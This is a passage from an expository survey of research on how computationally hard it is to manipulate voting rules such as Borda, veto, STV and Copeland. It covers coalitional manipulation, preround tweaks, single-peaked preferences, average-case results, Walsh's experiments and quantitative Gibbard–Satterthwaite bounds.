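The example above shows why. Under plurality, a manipulator who puts p first has nothing left to decide, but under veto or Borda the manipulator must still choose which rivals to rank lowest, and the coalition must spread its low rankings so that no rival stays ahead of p. Adding the same number to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, doesn't change who wins, so a rule that gives 7, 4 and 4 points is equivalent to plurality. Manipulation with weighted votes is NP-complete for every scoring rule except those equivalent to plurality and those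 under which all candidates always tie.

No such clean division is known when all votes have equal weight. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2016), in *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules*, proved that manipulation is easy whenever the number of different point values stays constant as candidates are added. This result covers veto, which has only two values, but not Borda, which gains a new value with each added candidate. They conjectured that no theorem neatly divides all the remaining rules into easy and hard.

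### When two manipulators are harder than one

Manipulation by a coalition can be NP-hard even when all votes have equal weight. Faliszewski and Procaccia list several rules for which manipulation is easy for one voter but NP-hard for two, provided that the number of candidates can grow. These include maximin and every version of Copeland that gives a candidate from 0 to 1 points for a tied head-to-head contest, except the version that gives half a point. That version is equivalent to the usual score of wins minus losses.

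The greedy algorithm lets a single voter manipulate these rules because a candidate's final score is fixed as soon as that candidate has a place on the ballot. With two ballots to fill, a rival's score depends on both. Suppose that p has three rivals in a Borda election and that each rival can take two more points without overtaking p. Each of the two manipulators puts p first and gives the rivals 2, 1 and 0 points in some order. If both cast the same ballot, one rival gets 4 points and overtakes p. If one of them reverses the order of the rivals, every rival gets exactly 2. In a larger election each rival has a different limit, and the manipulators must find two orderings that together keep every rival within its limit.

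For years no one knew whether that puzzle is hard in general, and in 2010 Faliszewski and Procaccia called the question an "enigmatic open problem." In 2011 Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger proved that coalitional manipulation of Borda with equal votes is NP-hard, and Davies and colleagues proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* that two manipulators are enough to make it hard. These results didn't settle the question for all larger coalitions, and *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) still described the case of more than two manipulators as open.

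Pairs of voters may still be able to manipulate Borda despite the new hardness result. Walsh (2011), in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?*, reports that result alongside considerable evidence that simple methods usually manipulate Borda easily. A coalition also has more votes than a single voter, so it may face a harder calculation but be more likely to have a manipulation available.

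### Adding hardness on purpose

The rules discussed so far were designed for purposes other than resisting manipulation. In *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm proposed making an existing rule harder to manipulate by adding a *preround*. Officials pair up the candidates, the loser of each head-to-head contest drops out, and the original rule chooses among the survivors. Adding a preround makes plurality, Borda and maximin NP-hard to manipulate, even for one voter with an ordinary vote. Manipulation can be harder still, depending on when officials fix the pairings.

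Manipulation is NP-hard when the preround pairings are announced before the vote. The proof starts from satisfiability, as the proof for second-order Copeland does. The two candidates for a variable and its negation face each other in the preround, and the manipulator's ballot breaks the tie between them, so the survivors encode a truth assignment. In the construction for plurality, each clause also has a candidate who starts two votes behind p, and four more voters rank that clause's literals first and the clause candidate next. If none of those literals survives, the clause candidate gets all four votes and beats p by two. So p wins only if every clause has a surviving literal, which means that the assignment satisfies the formula.

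When pairings are drawn at random after the vote, manipulation is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. The hard part is calculating the probability that p wins. In the elections that the proof uses, the manipulator's ballot has no effect on that probability, so the proof gives little reason to think that choosing the best ballot is equally hard.

Manipulation is PSPACE-hard when officials draw random pairings while voters are still answering. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Officials announce some pairings, ask every voter about certain pairs of candidates, then announce more pairings, and so on. The manipulator needs a plan for every way the draw might go, like a player in a game against chance.

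Adding a preround changes a rule less than replacing it would, and Walsh notes that it preserves some good properties. For example, if the original rule elects any candidate who beats all the others head to head, so does the modified rule. But the hardness proofs again apply only when the number of candidates can grow. With six candidates and pairings known in advance, the manipulator can still try all 720 ballots.

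Elkind and Lipmaa followed with two other designs in 2005. One combines two existing rules, using the first to eliminate some candidates and the second to choose among the rest. Conitzer and colleagues report that many of these hybrids are NP-hard to manipulate even when both component rules are easy to manipulate. The other design, which Faliszewski and Procaccia mention, modifies voting rules with *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Given the output for a random input, no fast algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Because the input is random, this is a form of average-case hardness. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of cryptography depends on them.

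### Why a ballot is a poor key

One-way functions bring voting closer to cryptography, but one important difference is that a cryptographer can lengthen the key. Each extra binary digit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but barely affects legitimate users. If computers get faster, the cryptographer can add more digits.

A manipulator in an election has to find a suitable ballot, and the number of candidates limits how many ballots there are to search. Five candidates allow fewer ballots than a 7-bit key has values, and ten allow fewer than a 22-bit key. A single voter has more possible ballots than a standard 128-bit key has values only with 35 candidates or more. A manipulator who knows the other votes can run the count for each possible ballot, even if a one-way function prevents working backwards from the desired winner to a suitable ballot. Adding candidates just to make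 this search longer would defeat the purpose of the election.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest two ways to make manipulation harder in practice. One is to make it require solving a problem that is hard in practice, such as factoring large numbers. The other is to use a rule that is slow to count, because officials count once but a manipulator has to simulate the count many times. If each count took an hour, trying all 120 ballots for five candidates would take five days on one computer, but only an hour on 120 computers. To get more protection, officials would have to use a slower count, which would delay the result for everyone.

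The preround results fall further short of what cryptography needs, because they establish only worst-case hardness.

### Voters whose preferences fit on a line

The reductions in these proofs need voters to disagree in complicated ways, and real voters may not. One simple pattern is *single-peaked* preferences, where all voters judge candidates by their position on the same line, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from a favourite on either side. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) showed in *The Shield that Never Was* that many of the hardness results disappear if every ballot, including the manipulators', must be single-peaked.

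The three-candidate Borda election above shows why. Both honest voters rank p last, and a single-peaked ballot never ranks the middle candidate last, so p must be at one end of the line. Only one single-peaked ballot then puts p first, because the other candidates must follow in their order along the line. The manipulators can no longer choose between p > a > b and p > b > a, so there is no PARTITION problem to solve.

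Putting p in the middle doesn't make Borda hard either. In that case p gets at least one point from every ballot and the two rivals together get at most two, so they can't both be ahead of p. The manipulators can all rank last whichever rival is ahead. This argument fails if second place is worth less than half as much as first place. Under a rule that gives 3, 1 and 0 points, the ballots a > p > b and b > p > a leave p behind both rivals, and the coalition again has to divide its weight between them. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that for three-candidate scoring rules where last place earns nothing, manipulation is NP-complete if second place earns something but less than half of what first place earns, and easy otherwise.

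| Points for first, second and third place | Any rankings allowed | Single-peaked rankings only |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (plurality) | Easy | Easy |
| 1, 1, 0 (veto) | NP-complete | Easy |
| 2, 1, 0 (Borda) | NP-complete | Easy |
| 3, 1, 0 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

These results are for coalitions with weighted votes. When preferences are single-peaked along a line, manipulating veto is easy with any number of candidates, because only the two candidates at the ends can be ranked last. Manipulating Borda is still NP-complete with four candidates, and Walsh had already proved that manipulating STV is still NP-hard with three or more.

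Adding candidates can also make manipulation easier. Suppose each voter rejects three candidates and gives a point to all the others. With single-peaked ballots, weighted manipulation is easy for three or four candidates, NP-complete for five, and easy again for six or more. With seven or more, every voter approves over half of the line, so the middle candidate gets a point from everyone. The coalition's candidate p can then tie with the middle candidate only if every honest voter also approves of p, which is simple to check.

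The theorems of Faliszewski and colleagues show that an NP-hardness proof for unrestricted rankings can be irrelevant to voters whose opinions have some structure, and that each rule needs a separate check. They don't show that hardness disappears in every real electorate. The researchers call the single-peaked case widely studied but extreme. Many elections involve more than one issue, and even when one issue dominates, a few mavericks will care about something else.

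If preferences fit on a line, electing the median voter's favourite is strategy-proof, so that rule needs no computational protection. When a referee asked why such an electorate wouldn't use it, Faliszewski and colleagues answered that voting rules are typically fixed in advance, and people can't change them whenever they suspect that preferences have become single-peaked. An electorate that already uses Borda or veto could therefore lose its computational protection if its politics came to revolve around one issue.

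## Whether typical cases are hard

Election designers need a voting rule that is hard to manipulate in typical elections as well as in the worst case. (No rule can be hard to manipulate in every election, because a manipulator could solve a few elections in advance and look up the answers.) By 2006, several researchers had tried and failed to design a rule that is usually hard to manipulate. That year, in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that no such rule exists if most manipulable elections have two properties, and they argued that almost any sensible rule will produce elections with those properties.

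### Elections with two possible winners

Conitzer and Sandholm set the manipulators a harder task than usual. Given the honest votes, the manipulators must find every candidate they can elect, along with ballots that elect each one. An election counts as manipulable here if they can elect more than one candidate. The two properties are:

- **Weak monotonicity.** If the manipulators can elect y at all, then x does not win when they all rank y first and x last. This must hold for every pair of candidates x and y.
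- **Two possible winners.** The manipulators can elect either of exactly two candidates.

When both hold, a simple algorithm works. The manipulators pick any ballots and see which candidate, x, wins. Then, for each other candidate y in turn, they all rank y first and x last and count again, stopping as soon as someone other than x wins.

In Bitotia, B wins if a single L supporter casts the honest ballot L > B > U. B still wins if the supporter puts U first and B last. Putting L first and B last gives the burying ballot L > U > B, which elects L if ties go to L. These three counts find both possible winners. In general, the algorithm needs at most one count per candidate. It uses the voting rule only to count votes, so it works for any rule that is fast to count.

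To prove this, let y be the only possible winner besides x. If the manipulators rank y first and x last, x can't win because of weak monotonicity, so y must. Therefore, if a share p of manipulable elections have both properties, then under any rule some fast algorithm fails on at most the remaining 1 − p.

This argument fails when there are three possible winners. In the weighted Borda election built from the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, the coalition can elect a or b by ranking that candidate first on every ballot. It can elect p only by splitting its ballots in exactly the right way, so an algorithm that always casts identical ballots will never find a way to elect p.

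The theorem matters only if most manipulable elections are weakly monotone and have only two possible winners. Weak monotonicity is easy to defend, because without it a ballot no longer expresses support for some candidates over others. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that a designer who accepts this can easily make manipulation hard by counting a ballot only if part of it encodes the solution to a hard factoring problem. The argument for expecting two possible winners is that the gaps between candidates' scores grow with the electorate. A near-tie between the top two is then unlikely, and one among the top three is much less likely, so most elections that a few voters can swing are contests between two candidates.

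They tested this on random elections. Their model starts from a "correct" ranking of the candidates, and each voter agrees with it on any given pair with a fixed probability. For each setting they drew 1,000 manipulable elections and computed a lower bound on how many had the required properties, because finding the exact number is NP-hard under some rules. With three candidates, one manipulator and a 60% chance of agreement, the share approached 100% for every rule they tried as the number of voters grew. At 50%, where voters rank the candidates completely at random (an assumption known as *impartial culture*), the share still rose above 70% for all the common rules. With five candidates, only STV fell clearly short, probably because its bound was very conservative.

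These simulations cover one family of distributions, and others could give different results. But officials don't choose voters' preferences, so a rule that is hard to manipulate only for contrived electorates is of little use to them.

Conitzer and Sandholm also looked for ways around their own theorem. One is to let weak candidates win occasionally. If officials pick two candidates at random and elect whichever beats the other head to head, no voter ever gains by lying. But a candidate who would beat everyone then wins with probability only 2/m, where m is the number of candidates, or 20% with ten candidates. Another is to send every voter who could have changed the result to a country where the result doesn't matter to them. If one candidate beats another by 51 votes to 50, all 51 of the winner's voters have to leave. Both schemes make a rule strategy-proof, so neither relies on computational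 hardness. The remaining idea is to use a rule whose winner is hard to compute, but they thought it unpromising because manipulators could use any method fast enough for the officials.

### Testing on the hard cases

A proof that manipulation is easy for some distribution of elections could always be a proof about an easy distribution. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, tried to avoid this by testing algorithms on distributions that concentrate on difficult elections. The hope was that an algorithm that usually succeeds there will usually succeed anywhere reasonable. They called a distribution a *junta* if it meets five conditions:

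- **Hardness.** The problem is still NP-hard when restricted to the elections that the distribution can produce.
- **Balance.** Both "yes" and "no" answers occur with at least some constant probability, so always guessing the same answer fails often.
- **Dichotomy.** Each election has either probability zero or at least a certain minimum probability, which may shrink exponentially with the size of the election.
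- **Symmetry.** The rivals of the favoured candidate p are interchangeable.
- **Refinement.** The favoured candidate never wins if all the manipulators cast the same ballot.

They then built a junta for weighted coalitions, with a fixed number of candidates and a family of scoring rules that includes Borda and veto. Under three-candidate Borda, the junta gives each manipulator a random weight between 0 and 1. If the weights add up to W, the manipulators can give 2W points to p, and each rival starts ahead of p by a random amount between W and 2W.

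Their algorithm extends the greedy one from 1989 to coalitions. The manipulators fill in their ballots one after another, each ranking p first and then the rivals from lowest current score to highest. If the two rivals' scores ever cross, they stay within one point of each other. The algorithm can therefore miss a manipulation only when the points the rivals can receive without passing p exceed the points the coalition must give them by less than about one. In these elections, the coalition has to solve something like PARTITION almost exactly. With 100 manipulators, W is around 50, the random leads vary over a range of 50 points, and the chance of landing in that one-point band is about 2%. This chance shrinks as the coalition grows.

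It is less clear whether success on a junta implies anything about other distributions. Procaccia and Rosenschein hoped it would but did not prove it, and they acknowledged that their choice of conditions was debatable. *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) showed that the first three conditions are too weak by themselves, by constructing a distribution of logic formulas that meets all three and for which satisfiability is easy to decide.

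For each length, the distribution gives nearly all the probability to two formulas, one obviously satisfiable and one obviously unsatisfiable, and a tiny share to every other formula. The hard formulas are still possible, so the hardness condition holds, but the dichotomy condition allows their probabilities to be so small that they hardly ever come up. Few people would conclude from this that satisfiability is easy under every natural distribution.

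Erdélyi and colleagues noted that they had left out the two conditions specific to voting, so they had not refuted the result about elections. Still, their example removes most of the reason to trust a junta as a stand-in for all other distributions. There is still a proof that the greedy algorithm works for one fairly natural distribution. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved separately that it also works when honest voters award points at random, except for an intermediate range of coalition sizes.

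For Borda with equal votes, Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that if some set of ballots from k manipulators would elect p, the greedy method elects p with at most k + 1 manipulators, whatever the distribution of votes. Suppose two honest voters rank a > c > b > p and b > a > c > p, two manipulators want p, and ties go to p. The two manipulators can elect p, but the greedy method needs a third.

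| Ballots counted | a | b | c | p | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest ballots | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | a |
| Add p > b > c > a and p > c > a > b | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | p, on the tie-break |
| Add instead the greedy ballots p > c > b > a and p > a > b > c | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | a |
| Add a third greedy ballot, p > c > b > a | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | p |

The first greedy ballot brings all three rivals to 5 points, and the rival that the second manipulator ranks second then reaches 7. But greedy ballots keep the leading rivals' scores close together, so little of the room below p's score is wasted. The three extra points that p gets from one more supporter therefore always make up the difference.

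Other methods do even better in experiments. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) tested a method modelled on packing items into bins, which found the smallest possible coalition in more than 99% of over 60,000 random elections. The best method in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* also found an optimal manipulation in almost every test election, even though the problem is NP-hard. *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules* (Keller, 2017) gives an approximation that also covers weighted coalitions, and its error becomes negligible relative to the candidates' scores as the number of candidates grows.

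### The square-root threshold

A coalition can often predict from its size alone whether it will succeed. Take Borda with three candidates and 10,000 honest voters who rank the candidates at random. The gap between any two candidates' scores has a standard deviation of √(2n) for n voters, so here it is typically about 141 points. Ten manipulators can change the gap by at most 20 points, which is usually too little. A thousand manipulators who all rank their preferred candidate p first, and divide their last places evenly between the two rivals, improve p's score relative to each rival by 1,500 points, which is almost always enough.

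The dividing line is around √n, which is 100 here. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, proved this for scoring rules with a fixed number of candidates and honest voters whose rankings are independent draws from the same distribution. As the electorate grows, a coalition much smaller than √n almost never affects the result. A coalition much larger than √n, but still a small fraction of the electorate, can almost always elect any candidate tied for the highest expected score.

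This gives a trivial algorithm for deciding whether a coalition can elect p. If the coalition is small, the algorithm fills in its members' ballots arbitrarily and checks whether p wins. If the coalition is large, the algorithm returns "yes" when p has the highest expected score, alone or tied, and "no" otherwise. It is almost never wrong for large electorates.

The condition about expected scores matters because even a slight average preference for one candidate gives that candidate a lead that grows in proportion to n, and a coalition that is a vanishing fraction of the electorate can't overcome it. A few hundred conspirators will therefore normally fail to swing a large election with a clear favourite, because they have too few votes rather than because manipulation is computationally hard.

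In 2008, Lirong Xia and Conitzer extended the threshold to *generalized scoring rules*. Such a rule turns each ballot into a list of numbers, adds up the lists, and chooses the winner using only the order of the totals. STV is a generalized scoring rule. With three candidates, comparing nine totals is enough to determine who is eliminated and who wins. Three are the candidates' initial first-place counts, and the other six are the two remaining candidates' votes after each of the three possible eliminations. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz note in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) that the class contains almost all common voting rules, though not Dodgson's.

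That left coalitions of about √n voters, where the answer isn't obvious in advance and hard cases might therefore exist. In many NP-hard problems, such as satisfiability, the hard instances cluster around a sharp threshold where the answer changes from almost always "yes" to almost always "no". Mossel and colleagues proved that manipulation has no such threshold. For every generalized scoring rule, a coalition of c√n voters has a probability of success that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as c increases, provided that the votes are independent, every ranking is possible and every candidate has a real chance of winning. They took this as a sign that manipulation is easy in practice, because problems with smooth transitions tend to be easy, though that tendency has been observed rather than proved.

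All of these results are about electorates that grow without limit, and they can be uninformative for real ones. Mossel and colleagues give an explicit value of c that is large enough for a coalition of c√n voters, out of n in total, to elect anyone it likes with a given probability. With three candidates, random votes and a 90% chance of success, their formula gives c ≈ 386. A coalition that large is smaller than the electorate only if there are more than about 149,000 voters. Much smaller coalitions surely suffice, but only experiments can confirm this.

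### Looking for hard elections

Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, first studied weighted votes under the veto rule with three candidates. A coalition must split its vetoes between two rivals so that both end up with at least as many vetoes as the favoured candidate, and Walsh solved this problem with a standard PARTITION algorithm. With random vetoes, a coalition of k manipulators facing n honest voters succeeded with probability close to 1 − ⅔e^(−k/√n), which is about 75% when k = √n. Even for coalitions of that size, the algorithm needed only a few branches of search to find a manipulation or prove that none existed.

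Walsh explains this with a rough calculation, presented as a heuristic argument. An election is hard only if the coalition has almost exactly the weight it needs, because a heavier coalition has many successful splits and a lighter one has none. When k is around √n, the honest votes vary so much that hard elections become exponentially rare as k grows. An exhaustive search takes about 2ᵏ steps, but fewer than one in 2ᵏ elections are hard, so they barely affect the average search time.

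Walsh found hard cases in "hung" elections, where every honest voter vetoes the manipulators' candidate and the manipulators have exactly twice the honest voters' total weight. To win, the manipulators must split the weight of their vetoes exactly in half. The computation needed to search for such a split rose rapidly once the weights had about as many binary digits as there were manipulators. Mertens's lists of random numbers were hardest to split evenly at about the same point.

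But adding a single voter with a random veto made the problem easy again, as long as that voter's weight was similar to a manipulator's. If the new voter vetoes the manipulators' candidate, the coalition no longer has enough weight, which is easy to check. If the new voter vetoes one of the rivals, the coalition has weight to spare, so many imperfect splits of that weight will work. The hard cases therefore require near-unanimity among the honest voters and an exact balance of weights.

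STV is a more demanding test, since manipulating it is NP-hard for a single voter with an ordinary vote. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, varied the numbers of voters and candidates from 1 to 128 in powers of two and tested 1,000 elections for each combination plotted. Some elections used completely random votes. Others used an "urn" model, which makes voters resemble one another by returning each drawn ranking to the urn with extra copies. Walsh set the number of copies so that the second voter had a 50% chance of copying the first. Single-peaked votes gave very similar results.

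Walsh also used real votes from ten teams of scientists, who ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft, and from a hiring committee at the University of California, Irvine, which cast ten votes on three candidates. These cases were easy too, but they are weaker evidence than they sound because the records were so small. To create elections with up to 128 voters and candidates, Walsh had to reuse the same ten votes many times and duplicate candidates, breaking the resulting ties at random.

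Across millions of elections, a computer nearly always found a manipulation or proved that there was none, and did so quickly. Walsh conjectured that this holds for one manipulator in any STV election with up to about a hundred voters and candidates. The search took a long time when there were both many voters and many candidates, but a single voter has very little chance of changing the result of such an election, so the hardness adds little protection.

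The experiments provide much less evidence about coalitions, because Walsh tested only those whose members all cast the same ballot. This avoids the problem of dividing votes, which makes manipulation by a coalition hard in the worst case. The search was easier for larger coalitions and hardest when the coalition was smaller than √n and unlikely to succeed.

### What more computing power buys

The running time of Conitzer and colleagues' algorithm for STV grows by a factor of at most about 1.62 with each candidate, which allows for more than 10²⁶ steps with 128 candidates. Walsh's searches took far fewer steps. With a fixed number of voters and random votes, the number of steps fitted a growth factor of 1.008 per candidate, so it less than tripled between 1 candidate and 128. With urn votes, the factor was 1.001.

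Growth was faster when voters and candidates increased together. This comparison also pits Walsh's improved algorithm against the earlier one, on a desktop computer with a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 processor:

| Voters and candidates (of each) | Mean steps, earlier algorithm | Mean steps, Walsh's algorithm | Mean time, earlier algorithm | Mean time, Walsh's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 570 | 55 | 0.6 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
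| 64 | 14,676 | 963 | 33 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 128 | 8,429,800 | 159,221 | 109 minutes | 3 minutes |

When the numbers of candidates and voters both rose from 64 to 128, Walsh's algorithm took 165 times as many steps, which is a factor of about 1.083 for each added candidate and voter. This growth is still exponential but much slower than the worst-case bound.

If the work grows by a factor b per candidate, a computer F times as powerful can handle log F / log b more candidates in the same time. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity that new AI chips add each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). At that rate, a millionfold increase takes 15 years.

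| Growth in work per candidate | Extra candidates from a millionfold increase | Extra candidates per year at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.62 (worst-case bound) | 29 | 2 |
| 1.083 (voters and candidates growing together) | 173 | 11 |
| 1.008 (voters fixed, random votes) | about 1,700 | about 115 |

The last column is a rough guide at best. Epoch's figure covers all AI chips sold, so it applies to a manipulator only if their share of the total stays constant. AI chips also may not suit this kind of search. The lower rows assume that Walsh's growth rates continue far beyond the sizes tested.

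At the sizes people use in elections, the typical search was already short on a desktop computer from the 2000s. Exponential worst-case growth is a strong defence in theory, because 29 more candidates cancel out a millionfold increase in computing power. But elections don't add the two candidates a year needed to offset faster chips.

Better algorithms also matter. Walsh made modest changes so that the search gives up on a line once the favoured candidate drops out, stops at the first success, and skips the second branch if the first one works. These made the search roughly 40 times faster with 128 voters and candidates, equivalent to about four years of growth at Epoch's rate. They also lowered the factor by which the search grows with each added candidate, from about 1.104 to 1.083. With the earlier algorithm, a millionfold increase in computing power would have allowed 139 more candidates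 instead of 173.

1.62 is an upper limit on the work that one known algorithm needs, and somebody could find a faster one. Nobody has even proved that the worst cases require more than polynomial time, because P versus NP remains open.

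## How often elections can be manipulated

Hardness can protect an election only if a manipulation exists. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees at least one manipulable profile, but if a rule had no others, nobody would need to worry about how hard the manipulation is to find.

Several quantitative versions of the theorem show that manipulable profiles can't be very rare if voters rank the candidates at random. They don't establish how often real electorates produce such profiles.

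### Distance and manipulation power

Some rules are almost never manipulable. For example, changing the winner of a dictatorship at a single profile makes very few profiles manipulable. A quantitative theorem therefore has to exclude rules that are too close to the strategy-proof ones.

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, measure how far a voting rule is from being a dictatorship and from having only two possible winners. They assume impartial culture, so every profile is equally likely. A rule's distance from dictatorship is the smallest share of profiles on which the winner would have to change to make the rule a dictatorship. With three candidates, its distance from having only two possible winners is the probability that the least successful candidate wins. The theorem covers rules for which both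 distances are at least ε.

They also define the *manipulation power* of voter i, written Mᵢ. Suppose voter i's ballot in a random profile is replaced with another random ranking. Mᵢ is the probability that voter i, judging by the original ranking, prefers the new winner to the old one. This voter uses no strategy and doesn't look at the other ballots.

For example, suppose that three voters use plurality to choose among a, b and c, and a three-way tie goes to a. If the other two vote for a and c, a voter who ranks b > c > a gets a by voting honestly and c by voting for c. The others vote this way with probability 2/9, the voter has that ranking with probability 1/6, and a random ballot puts c first with probability 1/3, so this case has probability 2/9 × 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/81. The same case with b and c exchanged adds another 1/81, and no other manipulation is possible. Each voter's manipulation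 power is therefore 2/81, or about 2.5%. This rule is 10/27 away from a dictatorship and 7/27 away from having two possible winners, so ε can be as large as 7/27, or about 0.26.

### The bound for three candidates

Friedgut and colleagues proved that for any such rule with three candidates and n voters,

M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ ≥ Cε⁶

where C is a positive constant that depends on neither the rule nor the number of voters. If the rule is *neutral*, meaning that it treats all candidates alike, the sum is at least C′ε² for another constant C′. A randomly chosen voter who casts a random ballot therefore gains with probability at least Cε⁶/n, or C′ε²/n for a neutral rule. They call their value of C "extremely low", so the general bound says something only about how the probability scales. Their value of C′ is reasonable.

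The proof shows in three steps that if manipulations are rare, the voting rule must be close to a dictatorship or to a rule with two possible winners.

The first step shows that if manipulations are rare, candidate c has little effect on whether a or b wins. Once every voter's preference between a and b is fixed, each voter can still rank c above both, between them or below both, which leaves 3ⁿ profiles. If a wins at one of these profiles but loses when one voter moves c down, then either that change or its reverse is a manipulation. If b is the new winner, the voter ranks a and b in the same order on both ballots, so switching in one direction gives the voter a winner they prefer. If c is the new winner, moving c down is a manipulation if the voter originally preferred c to a, and moving c back up is one otherwise.

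So if manipulations are rare, moving c down seldom takes a profile out of the set where a wins or out of the set where b wins. Harris's inequality implies that two sets with this property overlap at least about as much as independent sets would. But these two sets can't overlap, because each profile has one winner, so at least one of them must be small. If two random profiles agree on how each voter ranks a against b, the probability that the first elects a and the second elects b is at most six times the sum of the manipulation powers.

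The second step turns the voting rule into a method for ranking all three candidates. The method ranks a above b if a wins more often than b among the profiles in which each voter compares a and b the same way. It satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, because the order of a and b depends only on how voters compare a and b. It might produce a circle, with a above b, b above c and c above a. But by the first step, when a wins at a profile, the method nearly always ranks a above both rivals, which rules out a circle.

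The last step uses Arrow's impossibility theorem, which is roughly that a ranking method with this independence must either produce circles or be a dictatorship. Kalai, Mossel and Keller proved quantitative versions, in which a method that rarely produces circles is close to a dictatorship or to a method that always ranks the same candidate first or last. The original voting rule is then close to a dictatorship or to a rule with only two possible winners.

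For computational hardness, three candidates is the least interesting case, since a voter can simply try all six ballots.

### Where three outcomes meet

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2018), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, a paper that first circulated in 2009, extended the result to m ≥ 4 candidates for neutral rules. If such a rule is at distance ε or more from a dictatorship, a random profile is manipulable with probability at least

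ε² / (10⁴ n³ m³⁰)

The proof treats every profile as a point and joins two points if their profiles differ in only one voter's ballot. The voting rule divides the points into regions, one for each winner. Every manipulation crosses a border between regions, but many crossings don't count as manipulations because the voter prefers the old winner.

A manipulation must exist close to any place where three regions meet. Suppose two voters can together produce three different winners while everyone else's ballot stays the same, and neither of them decides the result alone. This is then a voting rule for two voters, so the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it.

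Isaksson and colleagues still have to show that there are many such places. They first prove that the border between a and b and the border between c and d are both large. They then draw a path from every crossing on the first border to every crossing on the second. Each path must switch borders somewhere, and at least three winners are within reach there. Only a limited number of paths lead to the same manipulable profile, so there must be many such profiles.

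Mossel and Rácz (2018), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the restriction to neutral rules and covered three candidates as well. The two large borders may now share a candidate, with voter 1 able to switch the winner between a and b, and voter 2 between a and c. They need many profiles that lie on both borders. In the main case, being on the first border depends almost entirely on how voters compare a with b, and being on the second on how they compare a with c. These comparisons are only partly correlated in a random ranking. An inequality known as *reverse hypercontractivity* then guarantees that two such events, each with probability at least p, happen together with probability at least p³. Their final bound, for any rule at distance ε or more from every strategy-proof rule, is

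ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶)

Both papers also show that a manipulator doesn't need to search all m! ballots. Their proofs connect two profiles only if they differ by one voter's swap of two neighbouring candidates. If such a swap changes the winner from a to b, and the swapped candidates aren't a and b themselves, the voter ranks a and b in the same order before and after, so either the swap or its reverse is a manipulation. The winner can therefore change without a manipulation only when the voter swaps a and b. Each border between profiles with different winners involves two candidates, so two borders involve at most four, and the refined proofs find enough manipulations that only reorder a block of four neighbours.

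A ballot with m candidates has m − 3 blocks of four adjacent candidates, each with 24 possible orders. With 20 candidates, a manipulator who can count the votes has at most 408 ballots to test, out of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ in total. So the probability that a voter succeeds by shuffling one block at random doesn't have m! in its denominator.

Friedgut and colleagues describe two other extensions. Xia and Conitzer proved that a random manipulation succeeds with probability of order 1/n for a fixed number of candidates, under five conditions that plurality, Borda, STV, Copeland and maximin meet. Dobzinski and Procaccia obtained a bound of ε/m⁸ for two voters, if the rule never elects a candidate whom both voters rank below the same other candidate.

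### What the bounds promise

Here are the bounds for 100 voters, five candidates and ε = 0.1. Both papers also prove a cruder bound as a step in proving the main one.

| Theorem | Lower bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Isaksson and colleagues, cruder | ε² / (2n³m⁶(m!)²) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Isaksson and colleagues, main | ε² / (10⁴n³m³⁰) | 10⁻³³ |
| Mossel and Rácz, cruder | ε⁵ / (4n⁷m¹²(m!)⁴) | 5 × 10⁻³⁷ |
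| Mossel and Rácz, main | ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶) | 10⁻³⁰⁴ |

There are about 10²⁰⁸ possible profiles in such an election, so a share of 10⁻³⁰⁴ is far less than one profile. The original theorem is stronger here because it guarantees at least one. The cruder bounds also do better, because five candidates can be ranked in only 120 ways. Isaksson and colleagues' main bound becomes stronger than their cruder one at 20 candidates.

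These bounds are *inverse polynomial*, so for a fixed ε the share of manipulable profiles can't shrink faster than some fixed power of n and m. Cryptographers usually call an attack's chance of success negligible only if it shrinks faster than every such power. By that standard, no voting rule that is far from every strategy-proof rule can make manipulation negligible when votes are random. This is what Isaksson and colleagues mean when they conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

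This result describes how the chance of manipulation scales, though, and implies very little about any particular election. Inverse-polynomial chances worry cryptographers because an attacker can keep trying. A voter gets only one profile per election, so an opportunity that arises once in 10³³ elections will never occur in practice.

The true frequencies are surely much higher than the bounds. Mossel and Rácz didn't try to optimise their bounds and doubt that their techniques could give tight ones. Under plurality with n voters, the share of manipulable profiles is of order 1/√n, which is a tenth for 100 voters, up to a constant factor.

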